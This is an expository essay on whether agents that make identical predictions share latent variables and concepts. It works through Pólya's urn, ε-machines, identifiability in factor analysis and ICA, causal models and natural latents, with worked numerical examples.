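# When do agents that make the same predictions share concepts and meanings?

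## What does it mean for two agents to predict alike, and what would it be to share a concept?

Two agents are in predictive agreement when they assign the same probability in advance to every outcome that both can observe. They may arrive at those probabilities in different ways. A meteorologist who reasons about fronts and pressure systems may issue the same forecast every morning as a statistical program that passes the same measurements through thousands of unnamed intermediate quantities. Philosophers have long asked how much else such agents have in common, and in particular whether they share concepts and mean the same by their words. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have taken up the question more recently.

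Philosophers have raised this question at least since 1975, when W. V. O. Quine pointed out that one could switch the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory without changing its predictions (quoted in Johannesson, *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, 2022). A related dispute is over when two scientific theories count as one. Some philosophers, mostly in the first two thirds of the twentieth century, held that identical predictions suffice. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) connects this position with operationalism, roughly the view that a theory is only a tool for making predictions, so two theories with the same predictions have nothing left to differ about. According to *Respecting Boundaries* (2023), most philosophers now think that identical predictions are necessary but not sufficient, because two theories can also differ about what exists and what the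 laws of nature are.

Others have more practical reasons to ask. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, want to know which concepts of an old theory must survive in its successor, and when people from different cultures, or a person and an AI system, can translate each other's ideas. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask in what sense two language models with identical outputs represent the same concepts. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians whether the internal variables of two models that predict identically must translate into one another, or whether an alien mind might divide up the world by concepts that humans cannot express. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives one reason the question matters. People value things like friends and trees, which are variables in their models of the world, and a machine meant to act on human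 values would need something in its model that corresponds to them.

### Models, observables and latents

The two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model, which assigns joint probabilities to several quantities. Some of these quantities are observables, labeled X1, X2 and so on, which both agents can see and predict. The rest are latent variables, or latents, which an agent does not observe but uses to explain the observables. Alice and Bob have the same observables, but their latents may be entirely different.

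An agent's predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the observables after averaging over the latents in its model. Suppose Alice thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of landing heads. Her predictive probability for heads on the first flip is the average, 60 per cent. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises her probability that it is the 90 per cent coin to 3/4, and her prediction of heads on the second flip rises to 75 per cent. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, mostly use the term for such step-by-step predictions, each conditional on what has happened so far. The difference doesn't matter, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Two agents with the same predictive distribution over a stated set of observables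 are predictively equivalent.

Two quantities are independent when learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity when this holds for someone who already knows the third. Alice's flips are not independent, because a first head moved her prediction of heads on the second flip from 60 to 75 per cent. But they are independent given the coin, because once she knows that she has the 90 per cent coin, the chance of heads on the second flip is 90 per cent whatever the result of the first.

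Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of the 90 per cent coin has about 0.47 bits because one can usually guess the outcome. The entropy of A given B is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B, and it is zero when B determines A. For example, a person who has the full record of two flips has no uncertainty about the number of heads. But a person who knows only that exactly one of two flips came up heads still has 1 bit of uncertainty about which one it was.

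Conditional entropy can measure whether a latent translates between models. Alice's latent is translatable if Bob's latents determine its value, which means that its entropy given Bob's latents is zero, or close to zero if an approximate translation is enough. If Alice's latent and one of Bob's each determine the other, the two are isomorphic.

The last basic term is KL divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its believed probability, averaged over the outcomes using the true probabilities. Levine interprets it as the average extra surprise from believing the wrong distribution. Mistaking the 90 per cent coin for a fair one adds about 0.53 bits of surprise per flip, while mistaking a fair coin for the 90 per cent one adds about 0.74 bits, so the measure is not symmetric. It is zero only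 when the two distributions are equal, so Alice and Bob are predictively equivalent exactly when the divergence between their predictive distributions is zero.

### The coin and the urn

Now suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a coin repeatedly. Alice thinks the coin has a fixed bias, a probability p of landing heads, and before the first flip she regards all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bob has no notion of bias. He imagines an urn that starts with one ball for heads and one for tails, and his probability for heads on the next flip is the chance of drawing a heads ball from it. After each flip he adds a ball for the side that came up. Statisticians call this Pólya's urn.

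After three heads in four flips, Bob's urn holds four heads balls and two tails balls, so he gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. Alice averages over every possible bias p, weighting each by p³(1 − p), the probability of the flips she saw if the coin's bias were p. Her average is 1/30 divided by 1/20, which is also 2/3.

They also agree about whole sequences. For heads, heads, tails, Bob multiplies 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and gets 1/12. For heads, tails, heads, he multiplies 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 and again gets 1/12, as he does for tails, heads, heads. Alice averages p²(1 − p) over all values of p and gets 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Fernández and Fernández (2021), in *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn*, show that the urn's probability for a sequence depends only on how many balls of each kind the sequence adds, and that it equals the probability of getting that sequence by picking a bias from a beta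 distribution (a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1) and then flipping independently. For an urn that starts with one ball of each kind, the beta distribution is uniform, like Alice's. Both agents therefore assign the probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! to any particular sequence of n flips with k heads.

It matters that the agreement covers sequences and not just single flips. A third observer, who treats every flip as fair and independent, also gives heads 1/2 on the first flip, and 1/2 on the second flip considered by itself. But this observer gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while Alice and Bob give it 1/3. The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is zero for sequences of any length, while the divergence from their distribution to the observer's is about 0.08 bits over two flips and grows as the sequences get longer.

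So they will never disagree about a bet on the flips, yet only Alice seems to have the concept of bias. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti slightly weakens that description. It states that if an agent's probabilities for an endless run of yes-or-no outcomes don't depend on their order, they are exactly the probabilities of someone who believes in an unknown bias, with one particular distribution over its values. Bob's probabilities don't depend on order, so the theorem applies to him. Fortini and Petrone add that the proportion of heads balls in the urn and the proportion of heads among the flips converge, with probability one, to the same limit. Before the first flip, that limit has the same distribution that Alice gives to the bias.

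After the four flips, Alice will say the probability that the coin favours heads is 13/16. If Bob works out what his own rule implies, he will assign the same probability to heads making up more than half of all flips in the long run.

On de Finetti's view, Bob is missing very little. As Fortini and Petrone present that view, probability is about observable events, and a parameter like the bias is only a tool for predicting future observations from past ones. Bob has a different tool that does the same job. But there is also a case for Alice's side, because she thinks of the bias as a feature the coin would have even if nobody ever flipped it, and she can ask how bending the coin would change it. Bob's urn changes with every flip, and nothing in his model corresponds to bending the coin. The dependencies between flips also differ in the two models. In Alice's model, all the flips are independent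 given the bias. In Bob's, given the contents of the urn after four flips, the later flips are independent of the first four but still depend on each other.

### Translation, concepts and reference

It would be a mistake to argue about whether Bob "really" has Alice's concept before separating three questions that the case runs together.

*Can one compute Alice's variable from Bob's?* This is a mathematical question with a definite answer once both models are specified. For the coin, the answer depends on how long the two have been watching. After four flips, the contents of the urn completely determine Alice's opinion about the bias, because she uses only the counts of heads and tails. They do not determine the bias itself, and her uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of about 0.18. After a thousand flips, two thirds of them heads, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015. The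 urn determines the bias exactly only in the limit of endless flipping, so translation here is a matter of degree. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions, which they call natural latents, under which Alice can be sure of a translation without having seen Bob's model.

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), but almost everything else about them is disputed. Schroeter and Schroeter argue in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals* that sharing a concept explains how people stay on the same topic, over time and with each other, when this is no accident. They also argue that it underlies relations such as saying the same thing and contradicting one another.

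A translation does not obviously provide all this. Suppose Clara thinks in odds and Alice thinks in probabilities, so that Alice's bias of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1 for Clara. Either can compute the other's number, and their latents are isomorphic. Whether they have one concept or two seems to depend on how finely we distinguish concepts, since a person could understand odds well and still have to learn what a probability is. The doubt is more serious with Bob. If Alice says that the coin favours heads, it is not clear that Bob can contradict her. Perhaps he can only make a claim about future flips that happens to deserve the same probability.

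*Do their words refer to the same thing?* Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it stands for. Suppose Dan models the coin just as Alice does but uses the word "bias" for the probability of tails. His latent is 1 minus hers, so the two latents are isomorphic, and he and Alice predict every flip alike. When she puts the bias at 0.7 and he puts it at 0.3, they are not disagreeing, because she is referring to the probability of heads and he is referring to the probability of tails.

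Two agents may also refer to the same thing even when their models do not match. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes the view that people have the concept of water because they interact in certain ways with H2O and defer to experts about what it is, not because of anything internal to them. If that is right, a child and a chemist can both refer to water even though nobody could compute the chemist's variables from the child's. Rey also describes "two-factor" theories, which split a concept into an internal component, useful for explaining what people think and do, and an external one that determines what the concept applies to. On these theories, two agents could share one component of a concept without sharing the other.

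### What the two agents must already share

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what the observables are. Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly that the two agents must not only give the observables the same probabilities but also accept a common way of dividing what they see into X1, X2 and the rest. Each may have other observables about which the two would predict differently. In the coin example, both must see a first flip, a second flip and so on, and both must sort the flips into heads and tails.

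The premise would fail if Bob recorded only whether each flip matched the one before it. The sequences heads-heads-tails and tails-tails-heads would then give him the same record. Alice could compute his data from hers, but he could not do the reverse, so he would have no opinion about heads that she could agree with.

Philosophers meet the same difficulty when they define empirical equivalence between theories. Johannesson defines it relative to a division of each theory's vocabulary into empirical and theoretical terms. On what he calls the traditional notion, two theories are empirically equivalent when they entail the same sentences in purely empirical terms. Bas van Fraassen objected that "some things are not observable" would then count as an empirical claim if "observable" is itself an empirical term. He proposed comparing only what the theories imply about the observable part of the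 world. Several definitions have followed, and Johannesson proves that some pairs of theories are equivalent under one definition but not another.

Predictive equivalence is also relative to a set of observables. Alice and Bob make equivalent predictions about the flips. If the observables also included the shape of the coin, or what happens to the flips after someone bends it, Alice could extend her model to make predictions that Bob's urn model doesn't provide. Agreement about probabilities can't settle whether two real speakers ever start from the same observables.

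## How can models that predict identically differ inside, and what removes each difference?

Alice and Bob can start from the same observables, have the same predictive distribution over them, and still have different latents. Bob may keep two states where Alice keeps one. His factors may be linear or nonlinear mixtures of hers. Or he may treat as a cause what she treats as an effect. For each difference, researchers have found an extra requirement that removes it, at least in part. Some requirements restrict the form of both models, and others enlarge the set of predictions on which the agents must agree.

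Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never give the same predictive distribution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that isn't identifiable. A computer draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. If Alice believes that μ is 1 and σ is 2, and Bob believes that μ is 2 and σ is 4, both give heads a probability of 0.69, and no number of results will show which of them is right. This difference is harmless, because Bob's z is just Alice's in other units. Researchers therefore usually ask for identifiability up to some class of harmless changes, such as a change of units or a new order for the same factors, so whether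 a model counts as identifiable depends on which changes they consider harmless.

### Duplicated states

Alice and Bob watch the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on from its first symbol. Alice's model alternates between two states, "expect 0" and "expect 1". Bob's model counts the symbols in fours, so it has four states. He expects 0 in states 1 and 3, and 1 in states 2 and 4. Alice and Bob always make the same predictions. Bob's state determines Alice's, so Alice's latent is translatable. Bob's latent is not translatable, because Alice's state doesn't determine his. When she expects 0, he could be in state 1 or state 3, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty if the two are equally likely.

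Some differences between models can be removed by forbidding distinctions that don't affect future predictions. A theorem proved by John Myhill and Anil Nerode in the 1950s shows how this works for machines that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. It applies to deterministic machines, in which the current state and the next symbol together fix the next state. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same result, acceptance or rejection. The smallest machine for a task has one state for each class of equivalent strings, and any other machine of that size is the same machine with its states renamed. If the task is to accept strings that alternate between 0 and 1 and begin with 0, there are three classes: strings that can be followed by 0, strings that can be followed by 1, and strings that have already broken the pattern. A machine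 that also counts symbols in fours has extra states, but the smallest machine doesn't need them because there are still only three classes.

Shalizi and Crutchfield extend the idea to random processes in *Computational Mechanics*. They group together all pasts that give the same probabilities to every possible future, and they call each group a causal state. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine of the process. By construction, someone who knows only the causal state predicts as well as someone who remembers the whole past.

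They then prove that the states of any equally good predictor map onto the causal states. Suppose one of Bob's states lumped together some pasts after which a 0 is certain and some after which a 1 is certain. In that state he would have to forecast with a mixture, so he would be unsure where Alice is sure. In general, a mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its parts have on average. So each state of an equally good predictor must lie inside a single causal state, except for pasts that have probability zero. Anyone who knows Bob's state can therefore compute the causal state.

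Uniqueness follows in a few lines. Write S for the causal state, R for the state of an equally good predictor, and H for entropy. One can calculate the information that S and R share in two ways, and the answers must agree:

H(S) − H(S given R) = H(R) − H(R given S).

Because R maps to S, H(S given R) is zero. If R also stores no more information than S, so that H(R) = H(S), then H(R given S) is zero too, and the two are isomorphic. Two agents who predict perfectly from the past and store no more than they need therefore have the same states under different names. Bob's urn of heads and tails balls already stored no more than he needed, since any two different counts lead to different predictions.

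Two agents can't check their agreement on infinitely long sequences, but agreement on sequences of some finite length may be enough. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, considers ε-machines with finitely many states in which some finite run of symbols reveals the current state. Let a be the smallest number such that each state of Alice's machine is revealed by some run of at most a symbols, and let b be the same for Bob's. Let d be the smallest number such that continuations of at most d symbols can tell apart any two states of the same machine. If the machines give the same probabilities to all sequences of length a + b + d + 1, they are isomorphic. For example, suppose a process produces 1s only in unbroken runs of even length. A 0 reveals that the machine is between pairs of 1s, and a 0 followed by a 1 reveals that it is in the middle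 of a pair, so a is 2. The next symbol can tell these states apart because a 0 is possible in only one of them, so d is 1. If Bob's machine has the same values, agreement on sequences of six symbols is enough to show that the machines are isomorphic.

Wieczyński's bound can be much smaller than the classical one. Suppose the last ten symbols of a binary sequence determine the odds of the next one, and each combination of ten gives different odds. Wieczyński's bound is then 22 symbols, while the classical bound, which depends on the number of states, is 2,047.

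The states discussed so far are ones that an agent computes from the past. Many models instead have a hidden mechanism that produces the data and that the past may not reveal. A hidden Markov model, for example, moves at random among unseen states and emits a symbol at each move. *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) proves a uniqueness result for finite hidden Markov models in which every state can eventually lead to every other. Two such models with the same predictions are isomorphic if, in each model, the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state, and no two states predict the same future. If either of these two conditions fails, models with the same predictions need not be isomorphic.

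One of their examples is a machine with two hidden states that produces long runs of 1s separated by single 0s. After a 0, an observer knows which state the machine is in. After a 1, it could be in either state, and the odds change with each further 1. Each count of 1s since the last 0 therefore gives a slightly different forecast, so the machine has infinitely many causal states. If Alice thinks in terms of the hidden states and Bob counts 1s, they make the same predictions. But Bob's count determines only the probability Alice should give to each hidden state, not which state the machine is in.

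Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) found in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* that a process can have more than one hidden generator with the minimum state entropy, even though its minimal predictor is unique. For example, if each symbol in a binary sequence differs from the one before it with probability 3/4, a predictor has to remember the last symbol, which takes 1 bit. A hidden generator needs a state entropy of only about 0.92 bits, and two different generators reach this minimum.

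In the first generator, state A always emits a 0, and state B emits a 1 with probability 3/4. After a 0, the machine goes to B. After a 1, it goes to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. The second generator is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged. Its state C always emits a 1, and its state D emits a 0 with probability 3/4. Suppose Alice believes in the first machine and Bob in the second. After a 1, Bob's machine is certainly in D, but Alice's may be in A or B. If the next symbol is a 0, she can be only 8/9 sure that her machine was in A. Neither Bob's latent nor the entire sequence determines hers. So economy leads agents to the same latents when those latents summarize the past, but it may not when the latents are supposed to generate the data.

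### Rotated factors

Factor analysis, a method common in psychology, explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities, called factors. The model is x = Wz + noise, where x is the list of a pupil's scores, z is the list of factors, and the matrix W contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1.

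Suppose Alice explains three tests by verbal ability v and numerical ability n. Bob explains them by general ability, g = (v + n)/√2, and by the difference d = (v − n)/√2, which is positive for pupils who are better with words than with numbers. Their loadings might look like this:

| Test | Alice: verbal | Alice: numerical | Bob: general | Bob: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
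| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |

The two models predict exactly the same scores because a Gaussian distribution depends only on its averages, variances and covariances, and these agree. The covariance of vocabulary and word problems, for example, is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 for Alice, and Bob gets the same number from 0.57 × 0.85. In general, the factors contribute WWᵀ to the covariances, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. If Bob rotates the factors by a matrix Q and adjusts the loadings to WQ, the contribution becomes WQQᵀWᵀ, which equals WWᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation. Every angle of rotation therefore gives another model with the same predictions. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain that there are too few covariances to determine the loadings, since n observables and n factors have n² loadings but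 only about n²/2 covariances.

Alice's pair of factors and Bob's pair are isomorphic, since either agent can get the other's by adding, subtracting and rescaling. Noise keeps both of them from knowing a pupil's exact abilities, so in practice they translate probabilities, and rotating Alice's probabilities for v and n gives Bob's for g and d. But no single factor of Bob's corresponds to a single factor of Alice's. Verbal ability alone accounts for only half the variance in general ability. It would be odd to conclude from the joint translation that Alice has the concept of general ability, since she may never have thought of adding her two factors, although she has everything she needs to form it.

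The freedom to rotate disappears if the factors are independent but not Gaussian. Suppose verbal and numerical ability are each spread evenly over the same range. A plot of the pupils' verbal ability against their numerical ability then fills a square. In Bob's coordinates the square stands on one corner, so a pupil with the highest possible general ability must have a difference of zero. Bob's two factors are therefore not independent. Gaussian factors would instead form a round cloud, which looks the same however the axes are rotated.

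Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one factor is Gaussian and the mixing is linear and invertible, the independent factors are unique except for their order, sign and scale. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the theorem to the fact that two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both sums is Gaussian.

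Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of a slightly less general version. When factors are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term per factor. If the rotated factors are also independent, the logarithm is also a sum with one term per rotated factor, so its mixed second derivatives with respect to the rotated factors must be zero. For Gaussian factors, every term is quadratic and has a constant second derivative, so any rotation meets this condition. For other distributions, the second derivative varies, and at some point it differs from factor to factor. At that point, only rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs meet the condition.

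The theorem is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), which can recover original signals from recordings that mix them. But the theorem applies only to agents who require their factors to be independent. Bob can keep general ability and the difference as his factors if he allows them to depend on each other, and his predictions will again match Alice's. So the theorem shows that two agents who both look for independent factors will find the same ones, but not that the world's real factors are independent.

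### Warped factors

Even independence and non-Gaussianity are not enough to identify the factors when the observables depend on them nonlinearly. Here the observables are x = f(s), where s is the list of factors and f can be any smooth, invertible function. Darmois showed in 1952 that it is easy to invent independent factors in this setting.

Suppose Alice and Bob both model the joint distribution of people's heights and weights. Alice uses two factors, height and weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so her two factors are independent. Bob uses weight and height percentile among people of the same weight, which are independent for the same reason. Both models reproduce the joint distribution exactly. A third agent could start from body mass index, or almost any other smooth function of height and weight, and construct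 an independent second factor in the same way. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, one can also stretch each factor to give it any distribution, so assumptions about the shapes of the distributions don't single out one model either.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the construction in 1999. It yields infinitely many spurious solutions, in which the factors are independent but are mixtures of the true ones (*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, 2023). The same problem arises for neural networks. Researchers had hoped that a network trained on unlabeled images would learn a "disentangled" representation, with one number for an object's position, another for its color and so on. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent latents has infinitely many thoroughly scrambled counterparts with the same distribution. There is therefore no reason,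 from the images alone, to prefer the disentangled latents to the scrambled ones.

Twisting a plot of two independent Gaussian factors shows how this can happen. The twist turns each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Because the cloud of points is round, the twist leaves its density unchanged, and the new coordinates are again two independent Gaussian factors. The twist can be undone, so the two pairs of factors are isomorphic as wholes, but each twisted factor depends on both of the originals in a complicated way. If one of the original factors was position, the points that share a given position would lie along a spiral in the twisted coordinates.

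*Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* argues that a preference for smooth solutions can be enough to recover the sources approximately when the mixing is only moderately nonlinear, and reports doing so with real mixtures of images. This result is more useful to engineers than to Alice and Bob, who may not know how nonlinear the mixing in their observables is and would need to share the preference for smoothness.

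The more general remedy is to give both agents more observations to explain. Suppose they also observe the season, and that the first factor varies twice as widely in summer as in winter while the second doesn't change. In summer the original cloud is an ellipse along one axis, so its coordinates are still independent. The twist turns this ellipse into a spiral, which makes the twisted coordinates dependent. If each agent has to explain all seasons with a single function f and with factors that are independent in every season, Bob can no longer use the twist.

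*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves a general theorem of this kind. If the extra observable, such as a season, a time or a class label, affects the factors' distributions strongly and in sufficiently varied ways, the factors are unique up to their order and an invertible change to each one separately. Each of Alice's factors then has one counterpart in Bob's model, which is much better for matching concepts than a joint translation. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe similar results for time series in which each factor depends on its own past. There, the factors must be independent across all time lags as well as at each moment, and these extra conditions rule out the false solutions. Other results restrict the mixing. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), for example, needs no extra observable but assumes that the observables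 depend sparsely on the factors.

More recent work has weaker requirements. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, try to recover only certain concepts rather than all the latents. They treat a concept such as redness as a direction in the latent space, and suppose that the agents have a general collection of images plus further collections filtered by concept, for instance by keeping only the dark red objects. Under mild conditions, two models that fit all the collections must agree on these concepts up to order, scale and a shift of the zero point. For n concepts, n + 2 collections are enough, while most earlier guarantees needed about as many as the latent space has dimensions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume nothing about the type of concept or the form of the function that produces the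 data. They prove that concepts are identifiable if the classes of observations are diverse enough. If only some of the classes are diverse enough, comparing those classes still identifies some of the concepts.

These theorems come closest to showing that two agents share individual concepts. But in the setting of Rajendran and colleagues, the theorem guarantees that both agents have the concept of redness only if someone has sorted the data by redness. That may be realistic for people, who learn many of their words from examples that others have picked out. The theorem gives less reason to think that an agent that learned from unsorted data has the concept.

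Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, instead use pairs of related views, such as two neighboring frames of a video. The LeJEPA method trains a network to represent both views alike while keeping the representations Gaussian overall. Suppose the world's latents are independent Gaussians, and each has correlation ρ between the two views. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the correlations of these parts between the views are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A network that makes the views agree as closely as possible must therefore avoid every nonlinear part, so its representation equals the true latents up to a rotation or reflection.

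They also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian latents. In simulations with as many as 1,024 latents, LeJEPA's representation accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of their variance. So the Gaussian distribution, which causes the trouble in the linear case, is what removes the warping here. The rotation remains. Two networks trained in this way would have isomorphic representations as wholes, but a single number in one would usually be a blend of many numbers in the other. For some purposes this does no harm, and Klindt and colleagues show that an agent can plan just as well with rotated latents if its costs are unaffected by rotation. (Under a diversity condition, identical predictions also fix the representations of some language models up to a linear map.)

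### Reversed arrows

The last difference concerns cause and effect. Suppose Alice thinks fire causes smoke. In her model, fire breaks out with probability 0.1, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.1 if there is none. Bob thinks smoke causes fire. In his model, smoke appears with probability 0.18, and fire follows with probability 0.5 if there is smoke and 1/82 if there is none. Both give a probability of 0.09 to fire with smoke, 0.01 to fire alone, 0.09 to smoke alone and 0.81 to neither. So their predictions will always agree if they only watch.

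Suppose someone switches on a smoke machine. Levine, who uses the same example, defines an intervention as a change that replaces the usual mechanism behind one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In Alice's model, the smoke no longer depends on fire, so the probability of fire stays at 0.1. In Bob's model, the smoke has its usual effect on fire, so the probability of fire rises to 0.5. The two models therefore give the same predictions about observations but different predictions about interventions.

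A shared assumption can sometimes replace the experiment. Suppose Alice and Bob both assume that one quantity is a multiple of the other plus independent noise, but they disagree about which is the cause. If everything is Gaussian, the model fits equally well in both directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this symmetry disappears when the variables are not Gaussian. If Alice has the direction right, the effect is a weighted sum of the cause and the noise. When Bob predicts the cause from the effect, his error is another weighted sum of the same two variables. By the fact behind Comon's theorem, these sums can't be independent unless the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, so Bob's model violates the assumption of independent noise.

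Without such assumptions, there is little hope of inferring causes from observations. Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers: what one will see, what will happen if one acts, and what would have happened if one had acted differently. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every causal model, the answers at a lower layer do not settle all the questions at the layer above. So for nearly any model Alice might hold, another model matches it on every observation but differs on some intervention.

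Two models can predict the same results for every experiment and still differ about what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a medicine. In Alice's model, half of the patients are robust and recover with or without it, and the rest don't recover either way. In Bob's, half of the patients recover only with the medicine and half only without it. Both models predict that half of the treated and half of the untreated patients will recover, whoever decides on the treatment. But a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway in Alice's model, and would not have in Bob's. Learning whether a patient is robust in Alice's model also leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the patient's type in Bob's, as much as before. Translating between the two latents requires knowing whether the patient took the medicine.

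An agent that copes well with interventions must know a good deal about causes. Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. An agent has to make a decision, and a tester who knows the agent's goal intervenes on the environment in many ways. The tester sometimes hides part of the environment from the agent, but always tells it which intervention is in force. Suppose the agent's choices are never worse than the best possible ones by more than a small amount δ. Then, for almost all environments of the kind Richens and Everitt consider, the tester can work out an approximate causal model from the choices alone. The error shrinks to zero as δ does. If the agent is perfect, the tester can recover exactly the causal graph and all the probabilities that bear on the agent's goal.

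The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that calling the fire brigade has a utility of −1, plus 4 if there is a fire, so that calling is worthwhile when the probability of fire is above 1/4. The agent can't see whether there is a fire. The tester switches on the smoke machine and also starts a fire with probability α, then slowly raises α. If the agent first calls when α passes 1/6, its probability of fire with only the smoke machine on must be 0.1, as Alice's is, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/4. Bob would call from the start, and the tester would have to put out fires with probability 1/2 before he stopped calling. Repeating this with other interventions reveals more of the agent's probabilities.

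The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the environmental variables that bear on its goal, so it is of little use for agents whose actions have long chains of consequences. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue goals in several steps. Even if the agent usually fails, the tester can recover how the environment responds to its actions, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n steps. But if the tester doesn't know the agent's goals, the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

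The causal hierarchy theorem and the theorem of Richens and Everitt both take the variables as given, so neither shows that two agents share latents. The hierarchy theorem compares causal models of the same named variables. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the tester chooses to manipulate "fire" and "smoke" and recovers probabilities for them. Levine stresses that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the recovered model. One agent might store the chance of fire as a single number, while another might track two blended quantities, neither specifically about fire, and combine them whenever it has to decide. If both always choose well, the tester will extract the same causal model from each.

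## When can an agent be sure that its variable can be translated?

The remedies so far restrict both agents' models or give both agents more to predict. Alice may know nothing about Bob's model, but she can still choose her own latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask which latents she should choose so that any Bob who makes the same predictions can compute them from his own.

Suppose a factory packs shoes in boxes, each with a left shoe and a right shoe of the same size. Each shoe has random scuffs that are independent of the scuffs on the other. The first observable, X1, is a full description of the left shoe, including its size and scuffs. The second, X2, is a full description of the right shoe. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every pair of descriptions.

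Wentworth and Lorell also assume that each agent's latents explain all the dependence between the two observables. A latent that does this is called a mediator, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. Size is a mediator here because someone who looks at the left shoe learns something about the right one, unless they already know the size. If an agent has several latents, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* bundles them into one variable, and only the bundle has to be a mediator.

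A variable is redundant if an observer can determine it from either observable alone. In symbols, there are functions f1 and f2 such that the variable equals both f1(X1) and f2(X2). Size is redundant, and so is the answer to "Is the size above 40?" A constant is trivially redundant.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, as the size of a pair of shoes is. Whether the size is above 40 is not a mediator, because someone who knows only that could still learn the right shoe's exact size from the left shoe. The full description of the left shoe is a mediator, but it isn't redundant, because nobody can work out the left shoe's scuffs by looking at the right shoe.

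### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, whatever both observables reveal is something they have in common, and a mediator has to account for everything they have in common.

To prove this for two observables, let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, and fix some value of M. Given this value, X1 and X2 are independent. So f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too, since each depends on only one observable. But they are always equal, because both are R. Let q be the probability, given this value of M, that R takes a particular value r. The probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal r is q × q because they are independent, and it is q because they are equal. So q² = q, which means that q is 0 or 1. Each possible value of R is therefore either certain or impossible once M is known, so M determines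 R.

The proof treats M and R as variables in one model, but Alice's latent and Bob's latents belong to separate models. No probability distribution covers both, so it isn't obvious what the entropy of her latent given his would mean. Redundancy solves this problem. If Alice's latent is f1(X1), Bob can define it in his own model, because X1 is also one of his observables. The claim that f1(X1) always equals f2(X2) is also only about observables, and the agents make the same predictions about those, so if Alice is certain of it, Bob must be too. The proof can then be carried out entirely within Bob's model.

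### The guarantee and its converse

Now suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latents form a mediator by assumption, so they determine hers. She doesn't need to know what his latents are. He might think in terms of foot lengths or the moulds the factory uses, and the size would still follow from them.

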